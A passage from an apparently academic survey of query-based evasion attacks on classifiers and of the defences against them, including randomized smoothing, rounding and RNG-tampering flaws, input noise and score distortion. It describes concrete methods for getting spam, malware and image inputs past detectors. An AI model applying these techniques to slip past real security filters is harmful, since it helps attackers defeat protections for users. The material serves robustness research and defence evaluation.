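| Maximum entropy, 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 | 95,000 |

The cost was never more than 1.5 times the minimum. The table leaves out the runs in which the attacker could not find a first feature that changed the label (16% of runs for naive Bayes and 28% for maximum entropy). A spammer could hardly send 261,000 test messages to a dummy account without attracting attention, so a polynomial attack may not be practical. But the defender can't treat these numbers as a guarantee, because they describe only one algorithm. Lowd and Meek designed it to be easy to analyse, and they note that knowledge of the domain can significantly reduce the number of queries.

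A query limit protects some unusual classifiers. Suppose a spam filter uses n yes-or-no features and lets exactly two inputs through. An attacker who knows the one less useful to them can find the other only by guessing among about 2ⁿ combinations, or roughly a trillion when n is 40. But such a filter would also block almost all legitimate mail.

### When one class region is convex

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended the attack to any two-class classifier whose flagged or benign region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. Linear classifiers qualify, as do anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere around normal data, but neural networks generally don't. The classifier must be fixed and deterministic, and the attacker must be able to query any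 point in feature space.

Suppose the flagged region is convex and the cost is the weighted sum used by Lowd and Meek. The inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around xᴬ. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each of which changes a single feature. If the classifier flags every corner, it must flag the whole diamond because the flagged region is convex, so the minimum cost is above C. If any corner is benign, the attacker has an evasion that costs C. For the toy detector with equal cost weights, the four corners at C = 0.3 score 1.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, so the detector flags all of them. At C = 0.4, lowering x₁ gives a score of −0.1, which is benign. The minimum cost is therefore between 0.3 and 0.4.

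The attacker narrows this interval with a binary search over C. If the starting bounds on the minimum are C⁺ and C⁻, reaching a factor k takes

L = ⌈ log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂ k ) ⌉

rounds of at most 2D queries. With 100 features, starting bounds that differ by a factor of 1,024 and a target within 10% of the minimum, L is 7 and the attack takes at most 1,400 queries. For long searches, a refined version reduces the growth from D × L to D × √L. Nelson and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than D queries, which is 100 in this example.

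The attacker evades the classifier without reconstructing its boundary. Mapping an arbitrary convex region can take exponentially many queries, but finding a small change that moves an input out of the region does not. A defender therefore can't assume that a boundary too complicated to copy is safe.

If the benign region is the convex one, it may touch the diamond somewhere between the corners, so checking the corners isn't enough. The attacker samples points from the benign region by a random walk, finds their average, and cuts off the part of the region on the side of that average farther from the diamond's center. With high probability, each cut removes at least a third of the remaining volume. The attacker stops when a sample is close enough to the center or when the remaining region is so small that it probably doesn't contain such a point. This method also works for Euclidean distance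 and other convex cost functions. The number of queries is polynomial, on the order of D⁵ ignoring logarithmic factors, but that is about ten billion for 100 features, which is too many to send to a real service.

The result is very different when the flagged region is convex and the cost is Euclidean distance. In the worst case, every algorithm then needs at least

( k² / (k² − 1) )^((D − 2)/2)

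queries to get within a factor k of the minimum. With 100 features, this is about 1.3 million queries for k = 2 and about 2 × 10³⁷ for k = 1.1. To see why, imagine a flagged region that is a ball around xᴬ with one thin slice cut off. The shortest way out is through the flat face left by the cut, and the attacker has to find its direction. In high dimensions, the slice takes up an exponentially small share of the ball's surface, so almost every query misses it.

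This lower bound far exceeds most query budgets, but it limits only how close the attacker gets to the minimum evasion distance. In the sliced ball, an attacker who misses the slice can still evade the classifier by leaving the ball in any other direction, at a somewhat greater distance. The query limit helps only if the largest change the attacker can tolerate falls between those two distances. The bound also holds for the hardest classifier in the family to evade, and a defender can't be sure of having trained that one.

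Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that real queries have to be legitimate objects, such as emails, and not arbitrary feature vectors. This requirement may raise the number of queries an attacker needs or make some evasions impossible, but nobody has used it to prove a lower bound in this setting.

### Query complexity and unpredictable boundaries

Głuch and Urbanke looked for lower bounds that depend on how the defender trained the classifier. In their model, the attacker submits at most q inputs and receives only labels. The attacker must then produce a single rule that specifies a change of length at most ε for every possible input. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the data distribution, the true labels and the training algorithm. Only the training set and any random choices made during training are secret.

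A query-only attacker's success is measured against the best white-box attack. If that attack causes errors on 60% of inputs, for example, the query-only attacker succeeds by causing errors on 30%. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries, q, with which some attacker succeeds for at least 99% of the training sets the defender might have drawn.

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. An attacker who asks q yes-or-no questions can receive at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and so can produce at most 2^q different rules. Suppose no single rule works against more than a share s of the classifiers that training might produce. Then 2^q rules together work against at most 2^q × s of them. To succeed with probability 1 − κ, the attacker therefore needs

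q ≥ log₂( (1 − κ) / s ).

A training process with unpredictable results has a small s and therefore a larger bound. Głuch and Urbanke describe this unpredictability as high entropy of the decision boundary. But the bound grows with the logarithm of 1/s, so large bounds are hard to obtain. If no rule works against more than one classifier in a million, the bound is only about 20 queries. A bound of 1,000 queries requires s to be about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

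If the attacker accepts a 10% chance of success instead of 99%, the bound falls by only about three queries. Revealing scores matters more, because the argument assumes that each answer carries one bit of information. If the classifier returns a 16-bit score, the same argument gives a bound only one sixteenth as large.

### Nearest neighbours and quadratic networks

Głuch and Urbanke's largest proven bound is for nearest-neighbour classification, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. In their artificial task, the two classes lie on parallel line segments in the plane. The classifier makes mistakes near stretches of a segment with no training examples, because the closest example is then on the other segment. These gaps occur at random, and an attacker who finds one learns almost nothing about distant ones, so the attacker has to search the whole length. This takes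 a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples.

This theorem uses a stricter definition of success, which requires the attacker to reach a fraction 1 − λ of the white-box error, where λ is a positive number that depends on the distance between the segments. An attacker who is satisfied with half the white-box error may need fewer queries. The theorem also doesn't give the constant of proportionality, so it can't be used to calculate a number of queries for a particular training set. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that nearest-neighbour classifiers behave similarly in higher dimensions.

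A classifier with a large query complexity isn't necessarily the safest choice. If the defender fits a straight line to the same data, the attacker can locate it with two binary searches, however many training examples there are. But a support vector machine places the line as far as possible from both classes, which here is halfway between the segments. In the theorem, the attacker can move inputs by only a tenth of the distance between the segments, which is too little to cross that line. With enough training data, the support vector machine has no errors for the attacker to find, so its security doesn't depend on a query limit.

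Głuch and Urbanke's other main example is a network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs. The data lie on two concentric spheres in D dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the network's decision boundary is always an ellipsoid. In an earlier experiment with 500 dimensions, such a network had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but white-box changes of length 0.18 caused errors on about half of the inputs.

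The proof replaces the network with a simpler model, in which all the errors form one cap that covers 1% of one of the spheres and points in a random direction. An attacker needs on the order of D queries to come close to the white-box error. Głuch and Urbanke also give an attack that reaches half the white-box error with on the order of D queries. It queries random points on both spheres, averages the misclassified ones to estimate the cap's direction, and moves every input in that direction.

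They conjecture that the real network needs at least as many queries as this model, because its errors are less predictable than a single cap. Their bounds for errors made up of several caps depend on another unproved conjecture. They also expect about D² queries to be enough to attack the real network, since roughly D² numbers describe an ellipsoid, but they don't prove this either.

### How much protection the bounds give

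A third result links query complexity to ordinary accuracy. Let E be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs and A the error rate under the best white-box attack. Under certain conditions, the query complexity is at least

log₂( A / (3KE) ).

The constant K measures how predictable the errors are. At any fixed point the attacker can reach, the share of possible training sets that lead to a mistake there must be at most K × E.

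If A is 0.5, K is 1 and E is 2⁻²⁰, or about one error in a million, the bound is about 17 queries. With an error rate of 10⁻²⁰, it is only 64. Practical attacks on image classifiers often need a few hundred queries or more. To guarantee protection against 1,000 queries with this formula, the error rate would have to be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰³.

The condition on K is also hard to meet in practice because separately trained networks tend to make mistakes on the same altered inputs. If half of all possible training sets lead to a mistake at some altered input, K × E is at least 0.5 and the bound falls below zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Mądry and colleagues, a transfer attack from a separately trained copy of the network reached about two thirds of the white-box error without querying the target, which is more than the theory requires for success. The comparison is approximate because the copy was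 presumably trained on the same images, which the attacker in the theory does not know. But public training data is common, and if the training process has no randomness, an attacker who knows the data can reproduce the classifier exactly.

Głuch and Urbanke also describe a universal defence that adds randomness to any accurate classifier for two well-separated classes. It combines smoothing with a random partition of the input space and at most doubles the error rate. If r is the distance between the classes and ε is the largest change the attacker can make, the query complexity is at least of the order of

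r / (√D × ε).

For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, √D is about 388. Ignoring the unspecified constant, the bound reaches one query only when the classes are 388 times as far apart as the attacker can move an input. A bound of 1,000 queries would require this ratio to be 388,000. Głuch and Urbanke say that a practical defence whose query complexity grew exponentially with D would arguably solve the problem of adversarial robustness, but their universal defence falls far short of this.

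Even a much larger bound would not cover the most common kind of attack. The attacker in this theory has to finish querying before producing a rule for the whole distribution, but a malware author usually wants to get one file past a detector and can use every query on that file. In the nearest-neighbour task, the attacker can pick one input and query a grid of points in the small disc around it. This will find any error region larger than the grid's spacing, and the grid's size doesn't depend on the number of training examples. Głuch and Urbanke recognise that the number of queries needed to attack a given point is a separate question, which their bounds do not address.

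### Can a third party certify a model through queries?

Someone who buys a classifier may want to check its robustness without seeing its parameters. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2020) studies a third party who can only submit inputs and read labels, and who tries to estimate the model's robust accuracy to within a chosen margin from a random sample of inputs. One query per sampled input is enough to estimate clean accuracy, but estimating robust accuracy requires the third party to rule out an error anywhere in each input's perturbation set S(x).

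A few queries can be enough if the third party knows what kind of boundary the model has. Suppose there are two features, the boundary is a straight line, and the attacker may change the features by a total of at most 1. The perturbation set is then a diamond, and any line that separates part of the diamond from its centre must cut off a corner. Querying the centre and the four corners therefore shows whether any allowed change to that input would change its classification. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, 738 inputs (3,690 queries) are enough to estimate robust accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

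Ashtiani and colleagues call such a group of points a witness set. For every classifier in the family, the labels of these points show whether any change within S(x) alters the prediction. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a finite witness set exists when there are only finitely many smallest regions of S(x) that a classifier in the family can assign to the other class. One query in each of these regions is then enough. For the diamond, the smallest regions are the four corners.

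If the attacker's limit is a Euclidean distance instead, S(x) is a disc, and no finite number of queries is enough. A line can always cut off a slice of the disc thin enough to contain none of the points the third party checks.

The third party can avoid this problem by accepting a less exact answer. In tolerant certification, the estimate only has to fall between the robust accuracy at radius 1 and the robust accuracy at radius 1 + γ, give or take the sampling error. The third party can query the corners of a polygon that fits between the circles of those radii around x. With a tolerance of 1%, 23 corners are enough. Because the boundary is straight, if all the corners have the same label as x, so does the whole inner disc. The number of corners needed to enclose a ball grows exponentially with the dimension, so this method becomes impractical with many features. The exponential lower bound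 of Nelson and colleagues comes from the same geometry.

Tolerance doesn't help with every family of classifiers. For example, suppose each classifier in a family labels a single point 1 and every other point 0. By VC dimension, the usual measure of complexity, this family is among the simplest possible. Yet any finite set of queries can miss the point labelled 1, so the third party can't tell whether that point lies inside S(x). Queries alone therefore can't certify a model about which nothing is known. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem because its certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, which a single point doesn't affect.

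An attacker limited to queries would almost certainly miss the exceptional point too, while someone with the parameters could find it immediately. The model is therefore safe in practice from query-only attacks on that point, but the third party cannot verify this from the labels.

### What an efficient attacker would reveal

Ashtiani and colleagues also connect attacks with certification. They call an attacker perfect if it finds an error in S(x) whenever one exists. If a perfect attacker fixes all its queries in advance, those queries form a witness set. A third party can then submit the same queries and, if they reveal no error, conclude that the input is robust. Nobody has proved that the practical attacks on neural networks are perfect.

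A perfect attacker can also help the defender train a robust classifier. Suppose the attacker queries only points inside the perturbation sets and needs no more than a fixed number of queries per input. The defender can add all these points to the training set, each with the label of the original input. If a classifier fits the enlarged set, the attacker finds no errors on the training inputs, and since the attacker is perfect, no such errors exist.

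Ashtiani and colleagues extend this to new inputs by assuming that some classifier in the family makes no robust errors and that the defender can reconstruct a suitable member of the family from a small part of the training data. The number of training examples needed is then proportional, up to logarithmic factors, to the VC dimension divided by the square of the permitted error. Robust learning would therefore need little more data than ordinary learning.

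The result also implies that if robust learning needs far more data than this for some family that meets the assumptions, no perfect attacker of this kind can exist. Ashtiani and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of robust learning may then matter less, because the classifier's remaining errors would be hard to find. But a real attacker doesn't have to be perfect. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who finds errors for 99% of vulnerable inputs, and Ashtiani and colleagues leave open whether similar results hold for such attackers.

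## How do smoothed classifiers fare under query attacks?

A smoothing certificate holds however many queries the attacker makes, but it applies to an ideal classifier that nobody can run. A deployed classifier estimates that classifier's vote from a limited number of noisy copies of the input, so its answer may change when a query is repeated. This randomness disrupts attacks designed for fixed answers, but it also gives a patient attacker new opportunities.

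### The ideal classifier and the deployed one

The smoothing theorem covers the ideal smoothed classifier g, which is deterministic despite the noise in its definition. The deployed version gₙ takes a majority vote over n noisy copies of the input and matches g reliably only when n is large. Maho and colleagues argue that earlier researchers overlooked this difference when they treated the certificate as settling whether attacks could succeed.

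In an earlier example, a class won 90% of the vote at σ = 0.5, which gave a certified radius of 0.64. A change of length 0.6 could reduce that class's share to 53%. The ideal classifier g would still return the right label, and the certificate remains true because it covers only g's label. But a vote over a finite number of noisy copies can return the wrong one. If all the other votes go to a single wrong class, this happens about 41% of the time with 11 copies, about 26% of the time with 101 copies, and almost never with 10,001.

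This randomness affects binary search most. On the boundary of g, two classes have equal shares of the vote, so gₙ returns either one with about equal probability, however large n is. A single wrong answer can make the search discard the half of the interval that contains the boundary, and every later query then falls in the wrong half. When Maho and colleagues repeated such searches, the results clustered around the true boundary only for large n.

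Smoothing also moves the boundary itself. For a point at distance βσ from the boundary of the base classifier f, Maho and colleagues approximate the probability that noise carries it across as

Φ(−β) ∏ᵢ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ),

where the κᵢ measure how sharply the boundary curves in each direction. If the boundary is flat, every κᵢ is zero and the probability reaches one half only on the boundary, so smoothing leaves it where it was. If the region of errors bulges towards the image, most noisy copies of a point on the bulge's edge miss it, and the smoothed boundary lies farther away. If the correct region bulges outwards instead, the boundary moves closer.

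In one example, a white-box attack reached the boundary of ResNet-50 and had to continue about 4 units in the same direction to cross the smoothed boundary. This measures how much smoothing weakened one attack on the unsmoothed classifier. An attack on the smoothed classifier might succeed with a smaller change to the input.

### Errors that occur with a chosen probability

Since gₙ may label an altered input correctly on one query and wrongly on the next, the attacker needs a new definition of success. Maho and colleagues call xₐ an adversarial example of level Pₐ for the original input x₀ if

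P( gₙ(xₐ) ≠ g(x₀) ) ≥ Pₐ.

An attacker satisfied with a 50% success rate can stop at the boundary of g. To succeed 80% of the time, the attacker must go far enough past it that each noisy copy has about a 62% chance of being mislabeled if the vote uses 11 copies, or 54% if it uses 101. By the smoothing theorem, this means going at least 0.31σ past the boundary with 11 copies and 0.1σ with 101. At σ = 0.15, these distances are about 0.05 and 0.02, so the higher success rate may require little additional change to the input.

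### Label-only attacks on ImageNet classifiers

Maho and colleagues attacked smoothed versions of ResNet-50 on 200 random ImageNet photographs. They used HopSkipJump, SurFree and RayS, the three label-only attacks described earlier, with up to 2,000 queries each. The ordinary network lost about 3% of its accuracy when smoothed with σ = 0.05 and 12% with σ = 0.15. A version trained on noisy images lost about 12% with σ = 0.25. They varied the number of votes and also included an adversarially trained ResNet-50 for comparison.

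The attacks' average perturbations were at least 30 times as large as the certified radii. More noise did not help much. The noise-trained network at σ = 0.25 was about as accurate and as hard to attack as the ordinary network at σ = 0.15, although its certified radii were larger. Against RayS, the noise-trained network was less robust than ResNet-50 without smoothing.

Fewer votes made all three attacks less effective. HopSkipJump and SurFree were affected more than RayS, which depends less on binary search. HopSkipJump needs an exact boundary point and sometimes crashed. Maho and colleagues conclude that a little noise and a few votes are enough to disrupt such attacks.

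A large certificate needs the opposite settings. With ten votes, the defender can barely certify anything at the usual 99.9% confidence. Even if all ten agree, the lower bound on the winning class's share is 50.1% and the radius is 0.003σ. The defender therefore has to choose between answers that make an attacker's search hard and a vote large enough to certify a useful radius.

### Why a 30-fold gap is not a safety margin

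A successful attack shows only that an error exists at the distance it reached, and there may be a closer one. An average also hides the images that needed the smallest changes. White-box attacks suggest that the nearest errors are often much closer than Maho's results imply. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) recount in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* that Cohen and colleagues attacked smoothed ImageNet classifiers directly and found errors for 17% of inputs within 1.5 times the certified radius and for 53% within twice that radius.

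The classifiers and test conditions differed, so the two ratios are not directly comparable. But label-only attacks leave a large gap even against undefended classifiers. In the measurements by Debenedetti and colleagues described earlier, HopSkipJump needed 1,752 queries to reach a median distance of 10 on an unprotected ResNet-50. With σ = 0.25 and 100,000 votes, no smoothing certificate can exceed 0.95. Much of the 30-fold gap could therefore come from the attacks' limited query budgets and the low maximum certificate.

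The way Maho and colleagues counted successes adds further uncertainty. They defined a success as an image that fools the classifier at least 80% of the time, which a real attacker would have to check by submitting the image repeatedly. To save time, they looked at the individual votes and counted a success when at least 80% were wrong. With 101 votes, this requires 81 wrong votes, even though an image already meets their definition if each vote has a 54% chance of being wrong. With few votes, an image can pass by luck. The shortcut also uses information that a label-only attacker lacks and leaves out the queries needed to confirm success.

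### Attacks designed for random answers

A year before Maho's experiments, *PopSkipJump* (Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause, 2021) adapted HopSkipJump to classifiers with random answers. It replaces the binary search with a statistical model of how the probability of the original label changes along the line between two images. The model assumes an S-shaped curve with an unknown centre, slope and noise level. After each answer, the attack updates its estimates of all three and chooses the query that should reveal the most about them. One wrong answer shifts the estimates slightly, whereas in a binary search it would permanently discard half the line.

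The attack then calculates how many altered copies it needs to estimate the boundary's direction as accurately as HopSkipJump would without noise. If noise flips a fraction ε of the answers at random, this step needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many queries. The factor is about 1.2 for ε = 5%, 1.6 for 10% and 100 for 45%.

It also places the altered copies much farther from the boundary. HopSkipJump's standard distance is the current size of the change divided by the number of input values. For a change of length 10 to a 224 × 224 colour photograph, this is about 0.00007. At σ = 0.15, copies this close together get almost identical vote shares, and random variation in the votes hides the difference. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that a much larger distance hardly affects the attack's performance on deterministic classifiers and makes it far more efficient on noisy ones.

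The next table shows their results on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, when a fixed share of the answers was randomly wrong. The distances are medians divided by the square root of the number of pixels, and smaller values mean a stronger attack.

| Random wrong answers | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, each query repeated three times | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
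| 5% | 0.022 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| 10% | 0.036 | 0.013 | 0.006 |

Repeating each query three times took more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump and still gave worse results at 5% and 10%. On noisier classifiers, matching PopSkipJump took so many repetitions that the query count rose by orders of magnitude.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the inputs of MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. PopSkipJump fooled these classifiers with changes about as small as those HopSkipJump needed without the noise, and the researchers conclude that such defences add almost no robustness against label-only attacks. However, each query returned a single noisy answer rather than a vote, and at high noise levels the attack could need a million queries. The noise therefore lengthened the search without moving the errors much farther from the inputs, which still helps a defender who can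 strictly limit queries.

An attacker with a large enough query budget may not need a special method. Chen and colleagues ran HopSkipJump against region-based classification, another defence that adds randomness at test time, and with enough queries the attack matched or outperformed the white-box attacks they tried. This is consistent with PopSkipJump's results if most of the classifier's answers away from the boundary were stable.

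Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples*, use the sampling procedure of smoothing to attack classifiers. Their attacker submits a batch of copies of a candidate image, each with random noise added, and calculates a lower bound on how often the classifier gets such copies wrong. The attacker then moves the centre of the noise closer to the original image while keeping this bound above a chosen level. New images drawn from the final distribution fool the classifier at least that often, up to the stated confidence, without further queries. Because the method estimates probabilities, noise that a defender adds to each query does not invalidate its estimates.

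On CIFAR-10, Hong and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers trained with Gaussian noise. The attack needed roughly twice as many query batches and larger changes to the images, but the attacker could still guarantee a 90% success rate on 87.2% of the test images. Hong and colleagues infer that smoothing with σ = 0.25 can have a certified accuracy of at most 12.8%.

This inference does not hold for the usual certificates, which cover only small changes. The attacker's noise alone, also with σ = 0.25, has a typical length of about 13.9 before pixel values are clipped to their valid range. Certificates with this σ cannot exceed a radius of 0.95, so an attack can succeed that far outside the certified ball without contradicting the certificate. Hong and colleagues also attacked the noise-trained classifier itself, without the vote that produces the certificate.

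None of these researchers ran an adaptive attack on a full vote over ImageNet photographs, so nobody has directly repeated Maho's experiment with attacks suited to it. But the results on smaller images suggest that few votes and little noise are not a reliable defense once attackers expect random answers.

### Submitting the same input again

An attacker can also exploit randomness without searching, by resubmitting the same input until the classifier makes a mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) consider this attack in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, all N answers are correct with probability pᴺ. In the example where 53% of noisy copies get the right label, a vote over 101 copies fails about 26% of the time. Ten submissions then produce at least one error about 95% of the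 time, even though the input lies inside the certified ball.

Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and dividing the results into votes of different sizes. They compared ordinary smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise for every query, so its answer to a given image never changes. Under repeated submissions, ordinary smoothing was less accurate than the fixed-noise version at every vote size, including votes over 100 copies. Votes over few copies worked best against Maho's attacks but were the most vulnerable to repeated submissions because their answers varied more.

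The fixed version also resisted a white-box attack about as well as ordinary smoothing once each vote used around five noisy copies of the input. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the measured robustness comes from averaging over nearby points rather than from unpredictability. But the usual guarantee requires fresh noise for every input, because an attacker facing fixed noise can search for an input that is misclassified under that particular noise.

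Another remedy is to abstain on close votes. Both Maho and Lucas tested plain majority votes, which always return a label. The prediction procedure described earlier abstains unless one class is clearly ahead. With its error rate set at 0.1%, it returns a label different from the ideal one in at most one submission per thousand on average. A persistent attacker can still cause many abstentions, but ten attempts are very unlikely to produce an error, though thousands may.

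### Rounding errors

The proof of the smoothing theorem uses exact real numbers, but computers round most numbers to limited precision. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this rounding can make a certificate false by a wide margin. When a computer adds noise to a pixel value, rounding makes some sums impossible, and the original value determines which ones. A base classifier can use this pattern to recognise the original value.

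The simplest example has one input value. The classifier subtracts 210/255 from the noisy value, adds it back and checks whether the result is exactly the same number. The check succeeds essentially every time if the original value was 210/255, but about 46% of the time if it was 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies, standard smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though 0 is only 0.82 away and gets the other label.

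The theorem relies on overlap between the distributions of noisy copies around two nearby inputs. These distributions overlap heavily in exact arithmetic, but on a computer they may have almost no points in common. Voráček and Hein estimate that for a typical CIFAR-10 image, some image differing by at most 2/255 per value shares only about two in ten million of its possible noisy copies. Without further assumptions about the classifier, we can then infer almost nothing about the second image from the votes on the first.

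The trick also works with a classifier that recognises 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Standard smoothing certified all of them at radius 3, although each had an error within a distance of 1. A dishonest vendor could use such a classifier to pass an audit on a known test set. Ordinary networks showed no comparable failure. With σ = 0.25, one network's certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 60.2% under the standard method and 60.0% under a corrected one.

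The correction gives the classifier noisy pixel values rounded to whole steps. The defender draws each rounded value directly, using random integers and probabilities computed to high precision, rather than adding noise and then rounding. This avoids uncontrolled rounding errors and needs only a source of fair coin flips.

Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when the defender draws the noise once and reuses it for a whole test set. A service under attack needs fresh noise, for the reason given above, which raises the time to 31.70 seconds. For ImageNet with 10,000 votes, the time rises from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Voráček and Hein attribute the extra time to their implementation.

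Rounding can also affect the calculation of the radius. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) searched for errors just inside computed radii with a white-box attack, which moves an input towards the decision boundary by the certified distance and then tries many neighbouring numbers the computer can represent. They found violations for up to 23.24% of MNIST images with a linear classifier and for 15.83% of the images attacked on an ordinary small neural network. Against smoothing on MNIST, the attack's success rate reached 21.11%, although the permitted sampling error was 0.1%.

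Many of these violations are tiny. In one example, the radius was wrong only in the thirteenth decimal place. The highest rates also depend on measuring the attacker's change with ordinary rounded arithmetic. When Jin and colleagues used a guaranteed upper limit on the change instead, the highest rate for linear classifiers on MNIST fell to 0.16%. They did not apply this stricter test to neural networks.

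Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is not a reliable fix, because rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers and the length of the calculation. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier that still had errors after they reduced its radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range guaranteed to contain the exact result. The defender then reports the lower end of the radius's range. On random linear classifiers, this reduced the attack's success rate to zero.

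### Tampered random numbers

A certificate is also wrong if the noise does not follow the distribution in the theorem. For the toy detector with σ = 0.25, 89.5% of noisy copies of the input (0.6, 0.5) stayed on the malicious side, which gave the correct radius of 0.313. If a fault halves the noise without the defender noticing, 99.4% stay on that side. The defender still uses σ = 0.25 in the formula and reports a radius of 0.626, twice the true distance.

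Dahiya and colleagues study an attacker who causes such errors deliberately by tampering with the random number generator. This attacker needs access to the defender's software, hardware or cloud provider, which a query-only attacker lacks. The researchers cite a precedent in cryptography, where the US National Security Agency promoted a standard generator that contained a backdoor.

One attack modified a widely used random number generator so that its normally distributed noise became slightly lopsided or had the wrong spread. In tests on 500 CIFAR-10 images, the strongest version inflated the certified radius by more than half for 28% of the images whose predicted label stayed the same. The largest increase, on a single image, was 81-fold. Subtler versions affected fewer images and were harder to detect. An attacker can also make radii too small, so that the defender wastes computation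 or rejects sound predictions.

Standard tests can miss this tampering because they examine the generator's raw bits rather than the noise computed from them. Three tests in NIST's suite detected every modified generator when given a million bits at a time. They needed more than 100,000 bits to detect the two subtlest versions, although NIST's minimum for these tests is 100. A test of whether 5,000 noise values followed a normal distribution also missed one version at NIST's usual threshold.

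Dahiya and colleagues therefore recommend applying several normality tests to about 100,000 noise values. They also want defenders to treat the code that produces the noise as part of the trusted system and inspect it for backdoors, since a bad generator can pass any fixed set of tests. Running NIST's full suite takes hours, so detecting tampering while a classifier is in use would require a separate, faster check.

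## Do defences aimed at the queries survive attackers who adapt?

A smoothed classifier disrupts query attacks as a side effect of its vote, but other defences are built only to disrupt them. These defences try to stop the attacker from finding the decision boundary, which they move little or not at all. Some add a little random noise, some return misleading scores, and others detect runs of similar queries. All three kinds hold off many standard attacks, but an attacker who knows how the defence works can often get around it.

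### Small random noise

The simplest defence adds Gaussian noise to each input and classifies the result once, without a vote. Ordinary users rarely notice, because most inputs lie far enough from the boundary to keep their labels. The noise disrupts an attacker's search more, because the search depends on small differences between scores. In the first section's example, an edit lowered a file's malicious score from 0.98 to 0.95. If the noise gives each score a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 0.14. The edit then appears to lower the score only 58% of the time.

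*Random Logit Scaling* compares several places to add the noise. With no defence, Square Attack fooled an ImageNet ResNet-50 on every image within 10,000 queries, changing each pixel value by at most 12.75/255. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to the inputs cut the attack's success rate to 75% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. Noise inside the network cut the success rate to 78% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Noise on the output scores cut the success rate only to 88% and lowered clean accuracy by 2.2 points.

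These defences also affect label-only attacks, because noise can flip the label near the boundary. Hong and colleagues found that adding noise to the input reduced the average success rate of existing attacks on ImageNet from 69% to 25%, with up to 1,000 queries per image. Adding noise to the scores reduced the success rate of label-only attacks from 60% to 24%, but that of score-based attacks only from 72% to 62%. Unlike PopSkipJump, none of these attacks accounted for the noise.

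### Averaging the noise away

An attacker can reduce independent noise by submitting the same input many times and averaging the answers. If one answer has standard deviation s, the average of n answers has standard deviation s/√n, so cutting the noise tenfold takes 100 repeats. In the example above, 100 repeats of each version of the file would let the attacker judge the edit correctly 98% of the time.

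Square Attack needed an average of 74 queries per image on the undefended ResNet-50. With 100 repeats per query and the same number of steps, it would need 7,400. At the rate limit of Google's image service mentioned earlier, the attack would take about four minutes instead of a few seconds.

*Random Logit Scaling* proposes a defence that is harder to average away. The defence multiplies all the logits, the network's raw scores before conversion to probabilities, by one random positive number drawn anew for each query. The ranking of the classes stays the same, so clean accuracy does not fall. With factors between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate on the ImageNet network fell from 100% to 49%. The paper also tested five other score-based attacks, and the defence generally worked better than random noise. When the attacker could change pixels by twice as much, Square Attack succeeded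 on 87% of images.

The next table shows how often Square Attack fooled a CIFAR-10 network when the attacker averaged repeated answers.

| Defence | 1 query per step | 10 | 25 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on inputs (0.01) | 56.8% | 82.7% | 97.0% | 83.7% |
| Noise on features | 58.9% | 71.6% | 84.9% | 83.9% |
| Noise on scores | 56.5% | 69.9% | 87.2% | 84.4% |
| Random scaling, 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 62.5% | 74.1% |
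| Random scaling, 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 75.7% | 73.2% |

The last two columns come from a smaller set of images, so small differences in them mean little. Some rates drop when repeats increase from 25 to 100, probably because a budget of 10,000 queries allows only 100 steps at 100 repeats. Even so, averaging roughly doubled the attack's success against random scaling.

An attacker may not need averaging. The DLR loss in AutoAttack does not change when all the scores are multiplied by the same number, so the random factor does not affect it. An attacker who uses this loss gets the same guidance as without the defence, as long as the service returns the scores precisely enough. The published adaptive tests relied on averaging and did not try this loss.

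### Fixed randomness

A defender can stop attackers from averaging away noise over repeated queries by computing the noise from the input and a secret key, so that the same input always gets the same answer. However, the attacker can change one pixel by one step, which barely affects the true score but produces new noise. Averaging over a hundred such near-copies works almost as well as averaging over a hundred repeats with fresh noise. If the defender instead gives all nearby inputs the same noise, the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one score from another. The defender therefore still needs a way to detect near-copies.

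### Scores that point the wrong way

Some defences distort the scores by a fixed rule. A 2022 defence called AAA divides the range of the margin, the lead of the correct class, into blocks. In its linear version, the reported margin rises within each block as the true margin falls. An attacker can defeat this version by searching for higher margins instead of lower ones. A second version mixes rising and falling stretches, but an attacker can reverse direction whenever the search stalls. On CIFAR-10, reversing direction raised Square Attack's success rate from 46% to 81%, but also raised the average number of queries per successful attack from 115 to 2,946.

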